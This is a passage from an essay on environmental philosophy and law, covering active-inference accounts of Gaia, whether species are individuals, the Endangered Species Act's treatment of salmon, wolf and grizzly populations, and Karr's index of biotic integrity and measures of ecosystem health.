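If it is hard to show from history that the biosphere regulates itself, one could look instead at how it is organized now. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed from the more general free energy principle, offers a way to do this.

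An organism survives only in a small part of the range of conditions it could physically be in. A lightning bolt destroys the difference in charge that produced it, but an organism persists, as Ramstead and colleagues note in *A tale of two densities*. The theory measures how unusual an observation is for a given kind of organism by its *surprise*:

surprise = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability that an organism of this kind will make the observation. An observation it makes half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and one it makes once in a thousand times has a surprise of about 10 bits. For a human, a body temperature of 37 °C is unsurprising, but 30 °C is very surprising and may soon be fatal. An organism that keeps its surprise low over time therefore stays within the conditions in which it normally lives.

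An organism has no direct way to calculate its surprise, so the theory uses a quantity that is never smaller:

free energy = surprise + error

The error measures how far the organism's implicit estimate of its surroundings is from the best estimate that its evidence allows. It cannot be negative, so an organism that keeps its free energy low must also keep its surprise low. The organism can lower its free energy by improving the estimate or by acting to change what it senses. For example, a lizard whose skin is cooling can move into the sun. We can describe the lizard as expecting warm skin and acting to make it warm, even if it has no such thought.

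*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (Da Costa, 2024) sets out the argument in three steps. The first divides the world into an inside and an outside, separated by a Markov blanket. The second treats the inside mathematically as estimating the outside, since each is informative about the other only through the blanket. The third divides the blanket into sensory and active states, which correspond to Critch's passive and active boundary. The argument also assumes a steady state, in which the system may fluctuate but the probability of finding it in each condition stays the same.

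### A blanket for the biosphere

Rubin, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Future climates*, apply this to the whole Earth. Their blanket isn't a surface such as the top of the atmosphere. They assign the parts as follows:

| Part | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Inside | The metabolic rates of the biosphere |
| Outside | Solar radiation at the Earth's surface |
| Active part of the blanket | Changes in the greenhouse effect and in albedo |
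| Sensory part of the blanket | Changes in global temperature driven by the oceans |

On this account, a brighter sun affects living things by warming the planet, and they respond by changing how much heat the planet traps or light it reflects. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the biosphere can be described as inferring how much sunlight there is and acting to keep the climate steady. In a later abstract, *Earth system resilience through planetary active inference* (Rubin, Da Costa and Friston, 2021), they use the same assignment to explain how the Earth recovers from disturbances.

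Daisyworld has a blanket like this. Anyone who knows the planet's temperature and albedo can calculate the sun's brightness, so information about the daisies adds nothing. But Watson and Lovelock also ran a version in which the daisies reflected exactly as much light as bare ground. Temperature still separates those daisies from the sun, but they don't affect the temperature, and the planet heats up as if it were lifeless. A Markov blanket is therefore not evidence of regulation.

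On the real Earth, the assignment has a more basic problem, because plants use light directly. If volcanic dust dimmed the sky for a season, photosynthesis would change before the oceans cooled. Some of the sun's influence on metabolism would then bypass the blanket, which is infiltration in Critch's sense. We could fix this by treating the light that reaches leaves as a sensory state and the sun itself as the external state. That seems reasonable, but it would be a different blanket, chosen because the original one did not work.

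### Critics and replies

Bruineberg and colleagues call a blanket in a model a "Pearl blanket" and a physical boundary a "Friston blanket". Rubin and colleagues have a model in which four groups of variables stand in the relations that a Markov blanket requires. To show that the Earth itself is divided this way, they would need evidence that the real variables stand in those relations and that this division is better than its many alternatives.

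Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, points out that even if the world were one vast causal network containing real Markov blankets, there would be far more overlapping blankets than anyone could use. If having a blanket made something an agent, the world would be full of agents.

*A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) presents a theory of every "thing" that can be statistically distinguished from other things, so the theory is meant to cover more than living things. Finding that the biosphere has a Markov blanket would therefore put it in a class that also includes stones.

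Other defenders add a condition to distinguish living things. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2018) discusses two pendulum clocks that hang from one beam and gradually fall into step. Each can be described as inferring what the other is doing, but neither can change how it relates to its surroundings, whereas an organism can choose among possible actions according to their likely consequences. This is a much better test for life, and the biosphere doesn't obviously pass it. Nobody has shown that the biosphere chooses in this way, and its forests and plankton seem to respond to the present climate more as the clocks respond to each other.

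Friston contrasts a cell, whose membrane serves as its Markov blanket, with a candle flame, which he thinks cannot have one because its particles are always changing. Nave's own objection is that cells also continually replace their membranes, so they resemble flames more than pendulums. An organism falls apart when it stops working, unlike a clock, which is still a clock after it runs down. A blanket describes how a system's structure channels its activity, but omits the activity that keeps rebuilding the structure.

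A defender can answer this with Beck and Ramstead's changing labels. The problem is also smaller for the biosphere than for a cell, because the biosphere's blanket consists of quantities such as temperature, not particular pieces of matter. Nave's more important point is that we cannot tell from a statistical pattern whether a system makes and maintains its own parts. The chemistry of the air is better evidence of this than any blanket, because living things replace the air's oxygen as it reacts away, though they do not make or replace sunlight or most of the rock.

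Aguilera and Buckley challenge the mathematics, arguing that blankets seem natural because people picture networks without loops or time, like the example of the visitor, the doorbell and the dog. Suppose the visitor rang a minute ago. The bell is now silent, but the dog is still barking and the visitor is still on the step. Even if we know the bell is silent, the bark is still evidence of the visitor, because both carry traces of the earlier ring. Feedback creates many more such traces. Past temperatures have affected today's forests, and also today's ice and clouds, which alter the sunlight at the surface. The forests and the sunlight are therefore likely to remain statistically related even when today's temperature is known.

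Critch's definition avoids this problem because it concerns how one moment affects the next, whereas active inference requires the inside and outside to be independent at the same moment.

Defenders grant part of the objection. Friston, Da Costa and Parr accept in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) that the independence requires certain terms in the equations to vanish. These terms describe circulating motion, in which a system keeps moving around a cycle without settling. Conor Heins and Da Costa replied to Aguilera and colleagues in 2022 that a lack of direct links between inside and outside doesn't produce a blanket on its own, but does when combined with suitable limits on this circulation. Others have argued that approximate blankets should be common in very large systems with few links. These replies show that blankets are possible in systems with feedback.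 It is unclear whether the climate meets the conditions, since it is full of cycles, from the seasons to the ice ages.

The assumption of a steady state is also doubtful over long periods. The rise of oxygen changed the atmosphere permanently, so the Earth three billion years ago was not fluctuating around the same conditions as it does today. A steady state might be a fair approximation over some thousands of years, but the Gaia hypothesis was meant to cover billions of years.

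Montgomery and Hipólito (2023), in *Resurrecting Gaia*, instead treat Gaia as a perspective that can be more or less useful, not as a hypothesis that could be false. We usually treat a person as one being, but we could also describe them as a collection of 40 trillion microorganisms, and neither description is more correct. This is a fair defence of Gaia as a way of thinking, but a perspective that no observation could contradict can't be evidence that the Earth regulates itself. Anyone who wants to base duties on that regulation needs such evidence.

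### What would settle each question

The best evidence about Gaia would come from other planets, because they would provide a population to study instead of the single case of the Earth. Boyle predicts that any lasting life elsewhere will come with an atmosphere far from chemical balance. But astronomers plan to search for life partly by looking for such atmospheres, so they might miss inhabited planets that lack them. Old planets with oceans and no sign of life would be more informative. If they were common, life would not be needed to keep a planet habitable. If young planets of this kind were common and old ones very rare, life would look more important, although the old ones might be rare only because life had started on most of them.

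Until then, modellers could simulate a lifeless Earth thousands of times from different starting points, add living things to half the runs, and count how many planets in each group kept their oceans. They would have to include organisms that damage the climate as well as those that stabilize it. Geologists could also check whether stable periods have become longer, but the Earth has had too few global catastrophes for a trend to be convincing.

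The blanket that Rubin and colleagues propose would be easier to test. In a detailed climate model, researchers could hold temperature, greenhouse gases and albedo fixed while changing the sunlight. The blanket would fail if plant growth also changed, which it very probably would, because photosynthesis uses sunlight. A revised blanket would need to pass the same test on data not used to choose it. To show that the biosphere regulates anything, researchers would also have to disturb the modelled climate with and without living things and find that it recovered better with them.

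## Are species individuals, and where does the law cut them?

Unlike the biosphere, a species competes with others of its kind and can split into two descendant species. Biologists therefore have many examples to compare, but they and philosophers still disagree about what sort of thing a species is and where one ends. Legislators who want to protect species have to draw a line anyway, and in the United States they often draw it around a single population of salmon or wolves rather than the whole species.

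### Gold and tigers

Philosophers traditionally treated species as kinds, like the chemical elements. Every atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it is and however it formed, and nothing else is. The number of protons also explains much of how gold behaves. Such a kind has an essence, a property that all its members have and nothing else has.

Species don't seem to have essences. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on species notes that biologists have struggled to find traits that all members of a species have and no other organisms do. Evolution explains why, since mutation keeps producing exceptions and related species inherit many of the same genes.

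Ghiselin (1974), in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem*, proposed that a species is an individual, in the logician's sense of one particular thing. If so, *Panthera tigris* is a proper name, like "Canada", and the species it names can have no instances and has no defining properties. A tiger is then a part of its species, much as a cell is a part of a tiger, not a member of a class. Ghiselin compared species to firms. A clerk belongs to a firm because of a relationship with it, whatever the clerk looks like, and the firm can replace all its staff and still be the same firm.

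Hull (1978), in *A Matter of Individuality*, argued that species must be individuals if they are to begin, change, split and die out, as evolutionary theory requires. If each atom in a gold ring gained a proton, the ring would stop being gold, but gold itself would not have evolved. Something that evolves has to last through the change, and Hull thought only a historical thing with a location in space and time could do so. So if animals exactly like tigers evolved on another planet, they would not be tigers, although atoms there with 79 protons would be gold.

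The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that one can describe the same facts by treating a species as a set of organisms linked by descent. Members of a set need not share an essence, and saying that a species has evolved just means that its later members differ from its earlier ones. Quarfood (1999), in *The individuality of species*, reviews this exchange and concludes that biologists can think of species as individuals but don't have to.

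Another philosopher, Richard Boyd, argued that species can be kinds without having essences. Tigers tend to have stripes, great size, retractable claws and solitary habits. No single trait is required, but the traits occur together because interbreeding, inheritance and a shared way of life keep producing the same combination. Boyd called such a group a *homeostatic property cluster*. His account explains why a vet who has treated ten tigers knows a lot about the eleventh. It works less well for species whose members differ greatly. A caterpillar looks more like other caterpillars than like the butterfly it will become, and it is connected to the butterfly by turning into it. Boyd can count this connection among the mechanisms that hold the cluster together, but similarity then plays a much smaller part in his account.

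*Species are, at the same time, kinds and individuals* (2019) argues that each species is both a class whose members share clustered properties and a whole made of parts. That seems reasonable for most purposes, since the descent and breeding that connect tigers also keep them similar. But something that resembles a species without descending from it would fit only the first description.

In April 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced the birth of what it called dire wolves, a species that died out more than 10,000 years ago. It had made 20 edits to the genes of gray wolf cells and cloned the edited cells. If species are individuals, the pups are gray wolves, however closely they resemble dire wolves, because they descend from gray wolves. On Boyd's account, whether they are dire wolves would depend partly on how many edits the company made and which properties they affected.

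Extinction is therefore more final on Ghiselin and Hull's view than on the older one. If all the gold in the world were destroyed, we could make more in a reactor, but a copy of a lost species would be a new species. An animal cloned from preserved cells, however, would belong to the old lineage, as does the cloned black-footed ferret born in 2020 from cells frozen in 1988.

### One thing, but not one with interests

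Ghiselin warned that people confuse the logical sense of "individual" with its use in biology as a synonym for "organism." The confusion matters because a species can be an individual in the logical sense without being an organism that fares well or badly. "What is an individual," from *Evolving Thoughts*, gives Mont Blanc as an example of an individual. It has parts, a location and a history, but nobody thinks it has interests.

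The thesis does remove one obstacle for holists, because a particular thing can be damaged, unlike a class such as the even numbers. On this view, the painless extinction of the last sixty birds destroyed something that had existed for thousands of generations. Ghiselin and Hull's arguments don't bear on whether it also wronged that thing.

They don't show that a species maintains itself either. Organisms breed because their ancestors were the ones that bred, and the species lasts as a by-product. Its parts also depend on one another much less than the parts of an animal do. If every tiger in Siberia died, the tigers in Sumatra would carry on, whereas a tiger's lungs would soon fail if its heart stopped. In 1969 Paul Ehrlich and Peter Raven argued that many populations of the same species exchange too few genes for breeding to hold the species together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy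 accordingly treats populations and lineages as typically individuals but not organisms.

Quarfood suggests that the case that species are individuals would be stronger if biologists found that natural selection acts on whole species. In 2010, Emma Goldberg and colleagues reported a good candidate for such selection in the nightshade family, where only some species have plants that can fertilize themselves. Species often gain this ability and apparently never lose it, so one would expect nearly all of them to have it by now. Goldberg and colleagues inferred from the family's evolutionary tree that self-fertilizing species die out often enough, relative to how often they split into new species, to keep the others common.

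This looks like selection among species, but it works by removing some of them, and no nightshade species does anything to save itself when it becomes rare. For someone who thinks protection should follow self-maintenance, a species remains a weak candidate for protection, even if it is as much a single thing as a mountain.

### Three concepts and a ring of salamanders

Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of where a species ends, and three have been especially influential. Under the *biological* concept, which Ernst Mayr did most to promote, a species consists of populations that can interbreed with one another and are reproductively isolated from others. Under one common version of the *phylogenetic* concept, it is the smallest group with a shared ancestry that biologists can tell apart from other such groups by an inherited trait. Under the *ecological* concept, it is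 a lineage with its own niche, or way of using its environment.

These definitions often classify populations the same way, but not in the case of the salamander *Ensatina eschscholtzii*, which lives in a ring of mountains around California's Central Valley. Plain-coloured forms live towards the coast and blotched forms inland. Neighbouring populations interbreed around most of the ring. In southern California, where its two ends meet, the coastal and inland forms interbreed rarely in some places and apparently never in others.

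| Concept | Where it would divide the salamanders |
|---|---|
| Biological | Nowhere, if one follows the chain of interbreeding round the ring; between the two forms, if one looks only at the south |
| Phylogenetic | Possibly in many places, because geneticists have found several old lineages around the ring |
| Ecological | Perhaps between the blotched forms, whose pattern hides them, and some coastal forms, whose colours seem to mimic poisonous newts |

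If a disease killed all the salamanders in the northern part of the ring, there would be two species under the biological concept where there had been one, although none of the surviving salamanders had changed. Anyone who measured the state of nature by counting species would record this as a gain. Ghiselin and Hull could accept the result, since an individual flatworm can also be cut in two. But a conservationist who looks only at species will miss much of what can be lost within one, which is a good reason to protect populations.

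### Populations as legal species

The United States has protected populations under the Endangered Species Act since 1973. The original Act allowed smaller groups of any fish or wildlife to count as species. An amendment in 1978 restricted this to vertebrates, according to the National Academies' *Species Definitions and the Endangered Species Act*. A "species" in the Act now includes any subspecies and any "distinct population segment" of a vertebrate species that interbreeds when mature. A population of trout can therefore be a legal species, but a population of mussels or oaks cannot.

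Congress didn't define "distinct population segment", a term biologists rarely used. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, recommended abolishing the power to list populations. Congress kept it, but a Senate committee told the agencies to use it "sparingly". Rohlf, in *There's something fishy going on here*, found it ironic that more than twenty years after the Act passed, the agencies still lacked a clear sense of what they should protect.

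Two agencies administer the Act, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service. They settled on a joint approach in the Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service's *Policy Regarding the Recognition of Distinct Vertebrate Population Segments* (1996), which has three tests, applied in order:

1. *Discreteness.* The population is markedly separate from others of its kind for physical, physiological, ecological or behavioural reasons. Alternatively, an international border separates it from them, and the two countries differ in how they manage or protect the animals.
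2. *Significance.* The population matters to the species or subspecies it belongs to. It might live in an unusual setting, leave a large gap in the range if it died out, be the only natural population left, or differ markedly in its genes.
3. *Status.* The population would count as endangered or threatened if it were a species.

Complete separation is not necessary, and the agencies pointed out that even some recognized species would fail so strict a test.

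Under the significance test, a population cannot qualify because of what it does for its ecosystem, such as pollinating trees or limiting deer numbers, though many ecologists would consider that first. The agencies reasoned that nearly every native population has some such role, so this criterion would not help them choose between populations, and that Congress had not given them the authority to use it. The Act's stated purposes include conserving ecosystems, but the units it protects are parts of species.

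The test can also exclude populations with clear boundaries. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Fish and Wildlife Service's refusal to list the western gray squirrels of Washington State, which the Service considered discrete but not significant. Marten Law's *Ninth Circuit Defers to Services' Interpretation of "Distinct Population Segments"* (2007) reports that the court deferred to the agencies' reading of the Act.

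International borders are the part of the policy that is hardest to defend as biology. A National Research Council committee had found no sound scientific reason to delineate species only by political boundaries. The agencies conceded that they sometimes used international borders as a matter of policy, and argued that this was reasonable in a national law. They refused to use state lines, which they thought would produce units of only local interest. A bear that walks from Montana into Alberta may therefore leave its legal species, but crossing the state line into Idaho would not by itself have that effect.

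### Waples's definition for salmon

Salmon pose the problem in an acute form because most of them return from the sea to breed in the stream where they hatched. Each stream can then have a partly separate population, and the west coast has a great many streams. Waples, in *Pacific Salmon, Oncorhynchus spp., and the Definition of "Species"* (1991), proposed that a population should count as distinct if it is an *evolutionarily significant unit* of its species. It must meet two criteria:

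1. It is substantially isolated, in reproduction, from other populations of the species.
2. It represents an important component in the evolutionary legacy of the species.

Waples, a biologist at the National Marine Fisheries Service, derived these criteria from two ordinary meanings of "distinct": "separate" and "different". The legacy is the genetic variety that past evolution produced and future evolution depends on. Isolation alone is not enough, because a population that a new dam cut off last year carries little genetic variety that the rest of the species lacks.

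Some salmon stray into other streams, so their isolation is a matter of degree. A standard formula from the geneticist Sewall Wright shows how quickly straying erodes differences:

F = 1 / (1 + 4M)

Here M is the number of migrants per generation that breed in their new home, and F is the share of genetic variation that lies between populations rather than within them. With one successful migrant every ten generations, F is about 71 per cent. With one per generation it is 20 per cent, and with ten it is about 2 per cent. The formula assumes many populations of equal size that have exchanged migrants at a steady rate for a long time, and it applies only to genes that natural selection doesn't affect. Selection can preserve important local adaptations even when many fish stray.

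Waples therefore set no numerical limit. He suggested asking what would happen if every fish in a stream disappeared. If strays would soon restore the population to about its old size, it was probably not a separate unit. For the second criterion, biologists should ask whether the fish are genetically distinct, live in an unusual habitat or show unusual adaptations. He conceded that no method would give a completely objective answer.

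The National Marine Fisheries Service adopted the definition in *Applying the Definition of Species Under the Endangered Species Act* (1991). Readers of a draft had objected that every habitat is unique if one looks closely enough, so the service replaced "unique" with "unusual" and "distinctive". It also stated that political boundaries alone should not define populations. Five years later it joined the Fish and Wildlife Service in accepting international borders for defining them, but it continued to use Waples's criteria for salmon.

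### The coho of the Oregon coast

For more than a century, people have also bred salmon in hatcheries. Workers kill returning females, fertilize their eggs, raise the young and release them into rivers. The released fish migrate to the ocean and back, and some breed in the wild. They may carry genes that the wild population needs, but they can also compete with wild fish and make local populations more alike.

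In August 1998 the fisheries service listed the coho salmon of the Oregon coast as threatened. It had decided that nine hatchery populations belonged to the same evolutionarily significant unit as the wild fish. But it listed only fish that had hatched in the wild, because it did not consider the hatchery populations essential to recovery. The Alsea Valley Alliance sued.

In *Alsea Valley Alliance v. Evans* (2001), Judge Michael Hogan struck down the listing. He accepted Waples's unit as a permissible reading of the Act, but ruled that Congress had allowed the agency to list a species, a subspecies or a distinct population segment, and nothing smaller. Once the agency had put hatchery and wild coho in one unit, it had to list both or neither.

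The distinction between hatchery and natural coho looked odd in practice. Hatchery fish may have made up as much as 87 per cent of the coho breeding naturally in the unit. The service treated the wild-born young of hatchery fish as natural, so an unprotected mother could have protected offspring. Hogan pointed out that two genetically identical coho could swim side by side with only one of them protected. The service could not easily have made the hatchery fish a separate unit either, because they shared rivers and interbred with the wild ones.

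Waples had foreseen much of this difficulty. He wanted officials to focus on fish whose parents had bred in the wild, reasoning that a hatchery is no substitute for a natural ecosystem. He also recommended excluding hatchery fish from a unit unless there was a compelling reason to include them, because it was often uncertain how closely they resembled the wild population. But the focus on wild-bred fish came from the Act's purpose, not the fish's ancestry, and many hatchery fish belong in the unit by the ordinary test of who breeds with whom.

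As Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain recounts in *Trout Unlimited v. Lohn* (2009), the service next adopted a 2005 policy under which any listing covers the hatchery fish that belong to the unit. But officials judge the unit's condition mainly by its natural, self-sustaining populations, and count hatchery fish according to what they contribute to those populations. For threatened units, the service also allowed people to catch hatchery fish whose adipose fin, a small fin near the tail, had been clipped before release. The fishing rules therefore restored the distinction between hatchery and natural fish that Hogan had removed from the listing, and the missing fin made it visible to anyone.

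The policy reduced the protection of wild steelhead, close relatives of salmon, in the upper Columbia River while bringing more fish under the Act. The service added six hatchery stocks to the unit and then changed the unit's status from endangered to threatened, partly because it now included them.

According to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Decision rendered in hatchery listing policy challenges* (2009), the foundation's clients challenged the policy because they thought it discounted hatchery fish, while environmental groups challenged it because they thought it gave those fish too much weight. Legal Planet's *Time for NMFS to lead on hatcheries* (2009) reports that the Ninth Circuit deferred to the agency and upheld the policy. By then the National Marine Fisheries Service (2008) had again listed the Oregon coho as threatened.

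### Wolves, bears and the position since 2024

The squirrel and hatchery rulings both relied on *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, but left earlier decisions, including these two, standing as precedents. Judges who hear new challenges have to decide for themselves what the statute means, and the phrase "distinct population segment" offers little guidance. The agencies' best argument is probably that Congress left the term open so that biologists could define it.

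The legal protection of gray wolves depends on how the law divides the species. In 1978 the wolf was listed as endangered throughout the lower 48 states except Minnesota, where it was listed as threatened (Congressional Research Service, 2009). Later governments repeatedly tried to reduce protection where wolves had recovered by creating separate population segments, but courts repeatedly stopped them. In 2025 wolves were still threatened in Minnesota and endangered in most other states, but they had no federal protection in the northern Rocky Mountains. In Oregon the edge of that region follows the centre lines of highways, so a wolf that crosses the road from east to west gains federal protection.

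In February 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service rejected petitions to restore protection for wolves in the Rockies and across the West. It found that the wolves of the northern Rockies were no longer a discrete population, because they had spread and joined other wolves. In August 2025 a federal judge in Montana, Donald Molloy, set aside the refusal to list western wolves and told the service to reconsider. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to remove gray wolves from the endangered species list throughout the lower 48 states.

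The service reasoned similarly about grizzly bears in January 2025, when it proposed a single segment covering the bears of Idaho, Montana, Washington and Wyoming. Montana and Wyoming had asked it to treat the bears around Glacier and Yellowstone national parks as separate segments and to end their protection. The service replied that neither population was a valid unit by itself.

Discreteness is therefore an awkward legal test, because a population that recovers tends to spread until it meets its neighbours, and officials can then no longer declare it recovered as a separate unit. State officials who have met the original targets can fairly complain about this. But the biology supports the service, since populations of bears or wolves that have begun to interbreed are less separate than before.

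### Found or chosen?

Biologists can discover how often salmon stray, whether the strays breed, and how long two populations have been apart, but no measurement can establish how much isolation is "substantial". The fisheries service acknowledged in 1991 that natural populations do not always have discrete boundaries. It also described how isolation occurs at several levels. Fish in one creek breed mostly with each other, but so do fish in one tributary and fish in one river system, so isolation alone could justify units of very different sizes. Choosing among them requires the second criterion, which depends on a judgment of importance.

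Rainbow trout show how a legal boundary can depend on the choice of test. Some stay in fresh water all their lives, and others, the steelhead, go to sea and return much larger. The two forms can interbreed, and under Waples's criteria, forms that exchange many genes belong to one unit. In California's Central Valley, however, the service listed the steelhead without the resident trout. The Ninth Circuit upheld the listing in 2010, though Judge Mary Schroeder's opinion noted that it departed from the service's earlier practice of classing interbreeding fish together. The service had switched to the 1996 policy, under which differences in body and behaviour can make a population discrete.

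Even precise genetic evidence may not settle which populations should count as separate units. Some Chinook salmon enter rivers in spring and others in autumn, and geneticists have traced much of this difference to one small region of the genome. In the upper Klamath and Trinity rivers, the two runs are otherwise very similar and interbreed. In 2021 the fisheries service declined to treat the spring run there as a separate unit. Its critics accept the genetics but argue that if the spring version of those genes disappeared, it might not evolve again for thousands of years. They disagree with the service about whether a unit should be defined by overall ancestry or by a single valuable trait.

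Some units are still much less arbitrary than others. Suppose geneticists measured how many breeding fish moved between every pair of streams on a coast. If most pairs exchanged either dozens of fish per generation or almost none, with few in between, the gap would mark boundaries that any competent biologist could find. If the rates formed a smooth range, biologists would have to choose where to draw the lines. Another test would be to give several teams the same data, without telling them which populations were in trouble or whose land was at stake, and see whether they drew the same units.

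Transplants would help assess the second criterion. If eggs from a neighbouring stream produced as many returning adults as local eggs did, over several generations, there would be little reason to think the local population was specially adapted. If the transplanted fish repeatedly failed, the local population would be much harder to replace. Waples mentions natural versions of this experiment, such as streams that the eruption of Mount St. Helens emptied of fish.

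No such experiment could have settled the Oregon case. The two coho in Hogan's example had the same genes, and everyone agreed that they bred together. The parties disagreed about whether it matters that a fish hatched in river gravel or a hatchery tray, which depends on whether the Act is meant to preserve salmon or salmon rivers.

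## Can damage to an ecosystem be measured? Indices of integrity and health

Preserving salmon rivers, and not only salmon, requires a way to tell when a river is in bad condition. A river has no membrane whose rupture would show harm, so the evidence has to come from the state of the river. Leopold made "integrity" part of his test of right action without explaining how to measure it. The US Congress gave officials the same problem in 1972, when it told them to restore and maintain the biological integrity of the nation's waters.

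Officials mostly responded by testing for chemicals. In 1981 the ecologist James Karr proposed counting fish instead, in *Assessment of Biotic Integrity Using Fish Communities*. A stream that engineers have straightened into a ditch may pass a chemical test, but its fish will have changed. Fish also live for years, so they reflect past conditions as well as present ones.

### Karr's index

Biologists catch the fish in a stretch of stream, identify them and usually release them. They then work out twelve measures, of which six concern which species are present, three what the fish eat, and three their numbers and condition. Darters, for example, are small fish that feed and breed on the stream bed, so they disappear early when silt covers it. Green sunfish tolerate almost any conditions, so a large share of them suggests that the stream is damaged.

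Each measure scores 5 if it is close to what a biologist would expect at a site with little disturbance on a stream of similar size in the same region. It scores 3 if it falls somewhat short and 1 if it falls far short, so the total for the 12 measures runs from 12 to 60. Karr gave Jordan Creek in Illinois a score of 58 ("excellent"). In Indiana, a natural channel through a small wood scored 44 ("fair"), and a stretch among intensively farmed fields nearby scored 32 ("poor"). Two stations on Chicago's waterways had no fish to score.

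*Assessing Biological Integrity in Running Waters* (Karr, Fausch and colleagues, 1986) added numerical thresholds. Six measures have fixed thresholds, and the thresholds for the other six depend on what a little-disturbed stream would contain. The entries below give the scores of an invented stream against two possible references, a protected stream in old woodland and the best stream left in a farming district. To keep the example simple, each measure that depends on the reference scores 5 if it is at least two thirds of the reference figure, 3 if it is at least one third, and 1 if it is less.

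| Measure | Invented stream | Woodland reference | Score | Farmland reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish species | 12 | 20 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| Darter species | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Sunfish species, except green sunfish | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sucker species | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Species that cannot tolerate disturbance | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fish caught | 200 | 400 | 3 | 250 | 5 |
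| Green sunfish | 8% | Fixed | 3 | Fixed | 3 |
| Omnivores | 30% | Fixed | 3 | Fixed | 3 |
| Insect-eating minnows | 40% | Fixed | 3 | Fixed | 3 |
| Top predators | 3% | Fixed | 3 | Fixed | 3 |
| Hybrids | 0% | Fixed | 5 | Fixed | 5 |
| Diseased or deformed fish | 1% | Fixed | 5 | Fixed | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **34 (poor)** | | **48 (good)** |

The stream's 200 fish rate as poor by one comparison and good by the other. Karr would prefer the woodland reference, but he noted that sites with excellent fish communities are difficult or impossible to find in many parts of North America. Biologists there have to use the best streams that remain. In one national survey, the US Environmental Protection Agency rated 26 per cent of river and stream miles good for fish relative to the "least-disturbed" sites. If all the streams in a region decline together, a stream can keep its rating while losing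 most of its fish.

### Health as vigour, organization and resilience

One way to avoid choosing a reference site is to ask how well an ecosystem works. In *What is a healthy ecosystem?*, Costanza and Mageau (1999) call an ecosystem healthy if it can maintain its activity and structure under stress. They measure its *vigour* by its activity, such as the rate of plant growth, and its *resilience* by how quickly it recovers from stress and how much stress it can absorb.

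*Organization*, the remaining component, depends on how many kinds of organism there are and how specialized the exchanges between them are. Costanza and Mageau take a measure of it from the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz:

organization = sum of (Tᵢⱼ / T) × log₂(Tᵢⱼ × T / (Tᵢ × Tⱼ))

Here Tᵢⱼ is the food that passes from i to j, T is the total flow, Tᵢ is everything that leaves i and Tⱼ is everything that enters j. Organization is the mutual information between where food comes from and where it goes. Suppose two kinds of insect eat a total of 100 units from two kinds of plant. If each kind of insect eats only its own kind of plant, 50 units pass along each of two links, and organization is 1 bit. If both kinds of insect eat both plants equally, 25 units pass along each of four links, and organization is 0.

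But if one plant fails, the specialist that depends on it starves, whereas a generalist can switch to the other plant. More organization can therefore mean less resilience, so an overall assessment requires deciding how much weight to give each. Costanza and Mageau accept that this choice involves value judgments.

This standard can disagree sharply with Karr's. A pond full of introduced species could be productive, well organized and quick to recover, and still score badly for integrity. The standard also doesn't fully remove the need for a baseline. Costanza and Mageau say that when fertilizer turns a clear lake green, the process is unhealthy because it ends the clear lake's life too soon. They also note that the change begins the life of a different kind of lake, which has plenty of vigour and may be hard to turn back. Treating the change as a death therefore requires having already chosen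 the clear lake as the baseline.

### Adding unlike things together

In 1993 Glenn Suter published an influential critique of both the indices and the idea of ecosystem health. He objected that a sum of unlike quantities has no clear meaning, since very different ecosystems can get the same total.

In Karr's own data, the Indiana stream in the wood and a stretch of the Fox River in Illinois both scored 44 for different reasons, so the score would be almost no help to someone trying to improve either place. The Indiana stream had no top predators and none of the species that cannot tolerate disturbance, but it had few omnivores and no green sunfish. The Fox River had two of the sensitive species and a few predators, but more omnivores and quite a lot of green sunfish.

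Karr was aware of the danger. He called the values of 1, 3 and 5 arbitrary, wanted people to read the total alongside the separate measures, and hesitated to publish class boundaries because others might accept them uncritically. The separate measures can also help identify a cause. Karr and colleagues found that treated sewage reduced the number of fish and changed the balance of diets, whereas damage to the stream bed and banks mostly affected the darters. Reading the separate measures addresses the danger well for a biologist who has the full table, but less well for a legislator who sees only the total.

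Suter's other objection was that ecosystems are not organisms and so cannot be healthy or ill. In *Don't Take Your Ecosystem to a Doctor*, a blog post based on an interview with Suter, Soderlund (2013) concludes that the metaphor gives scientists no measurable goals but helps in talking to the public. Rapport had replied to such critics in *Ecosystem Health* in 1995 that one can speak of an ecosystem's health without thinking of it as an organism. People speak of a healthy economy in the same way, though whether an economy is healthy depends partly on what they want from it. Whether a marsh is healthy may also depend partly on what people want from it.

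### Choosing the reference state

Robert Lackey, a fisheries scientist, argues in *Is ecosystem health a useful metaphor in science* (2017) that neither a swamp nor a rice paddy is healthy except in light of someone's values or policy goals. Scientists can measure how close an ecosystem is to the condition a society has chosen, but they cannot make that choice.

Ecologists who use "natural" conditions as the reference still have to choose a period. *Quantifying Ecological Integrity of Terrestrial Systems* defines integrity as the extent to which an ecosystem stays within its natural range of variation, meaning the range likely without human disturbance. Because undisturbed places are now rare, ecologists in the United States and Canada often use the period before European settlement instead. Indigenous peoples had been burning, hunting and farming there for thousands of years, so this reference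 includes considerable human influence. One could defend the choice because most native species were still present then, but that is a reason to value the period and doesn't show that it was natural.

A reference that depends on values need not be arbitrary. Davis (2024) argues that measuring an ecosystem's health requires judgments about what to compare it with and what would count as the same ecosystem, but distinguishes these judgments from mere preferences. Karr and colleagues point out that chemical standards also depend on judgment, since somebody has to decide how much of a pollutant is tolerable, yet few people consider those standards arbitrary. This comparison only partly supports Karr, because a limit on mercury can be justified by the harm mercury does to people and fish, while the choice of a reference stream needs some other justification.

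### Do ecosystems change too much to have integrity?

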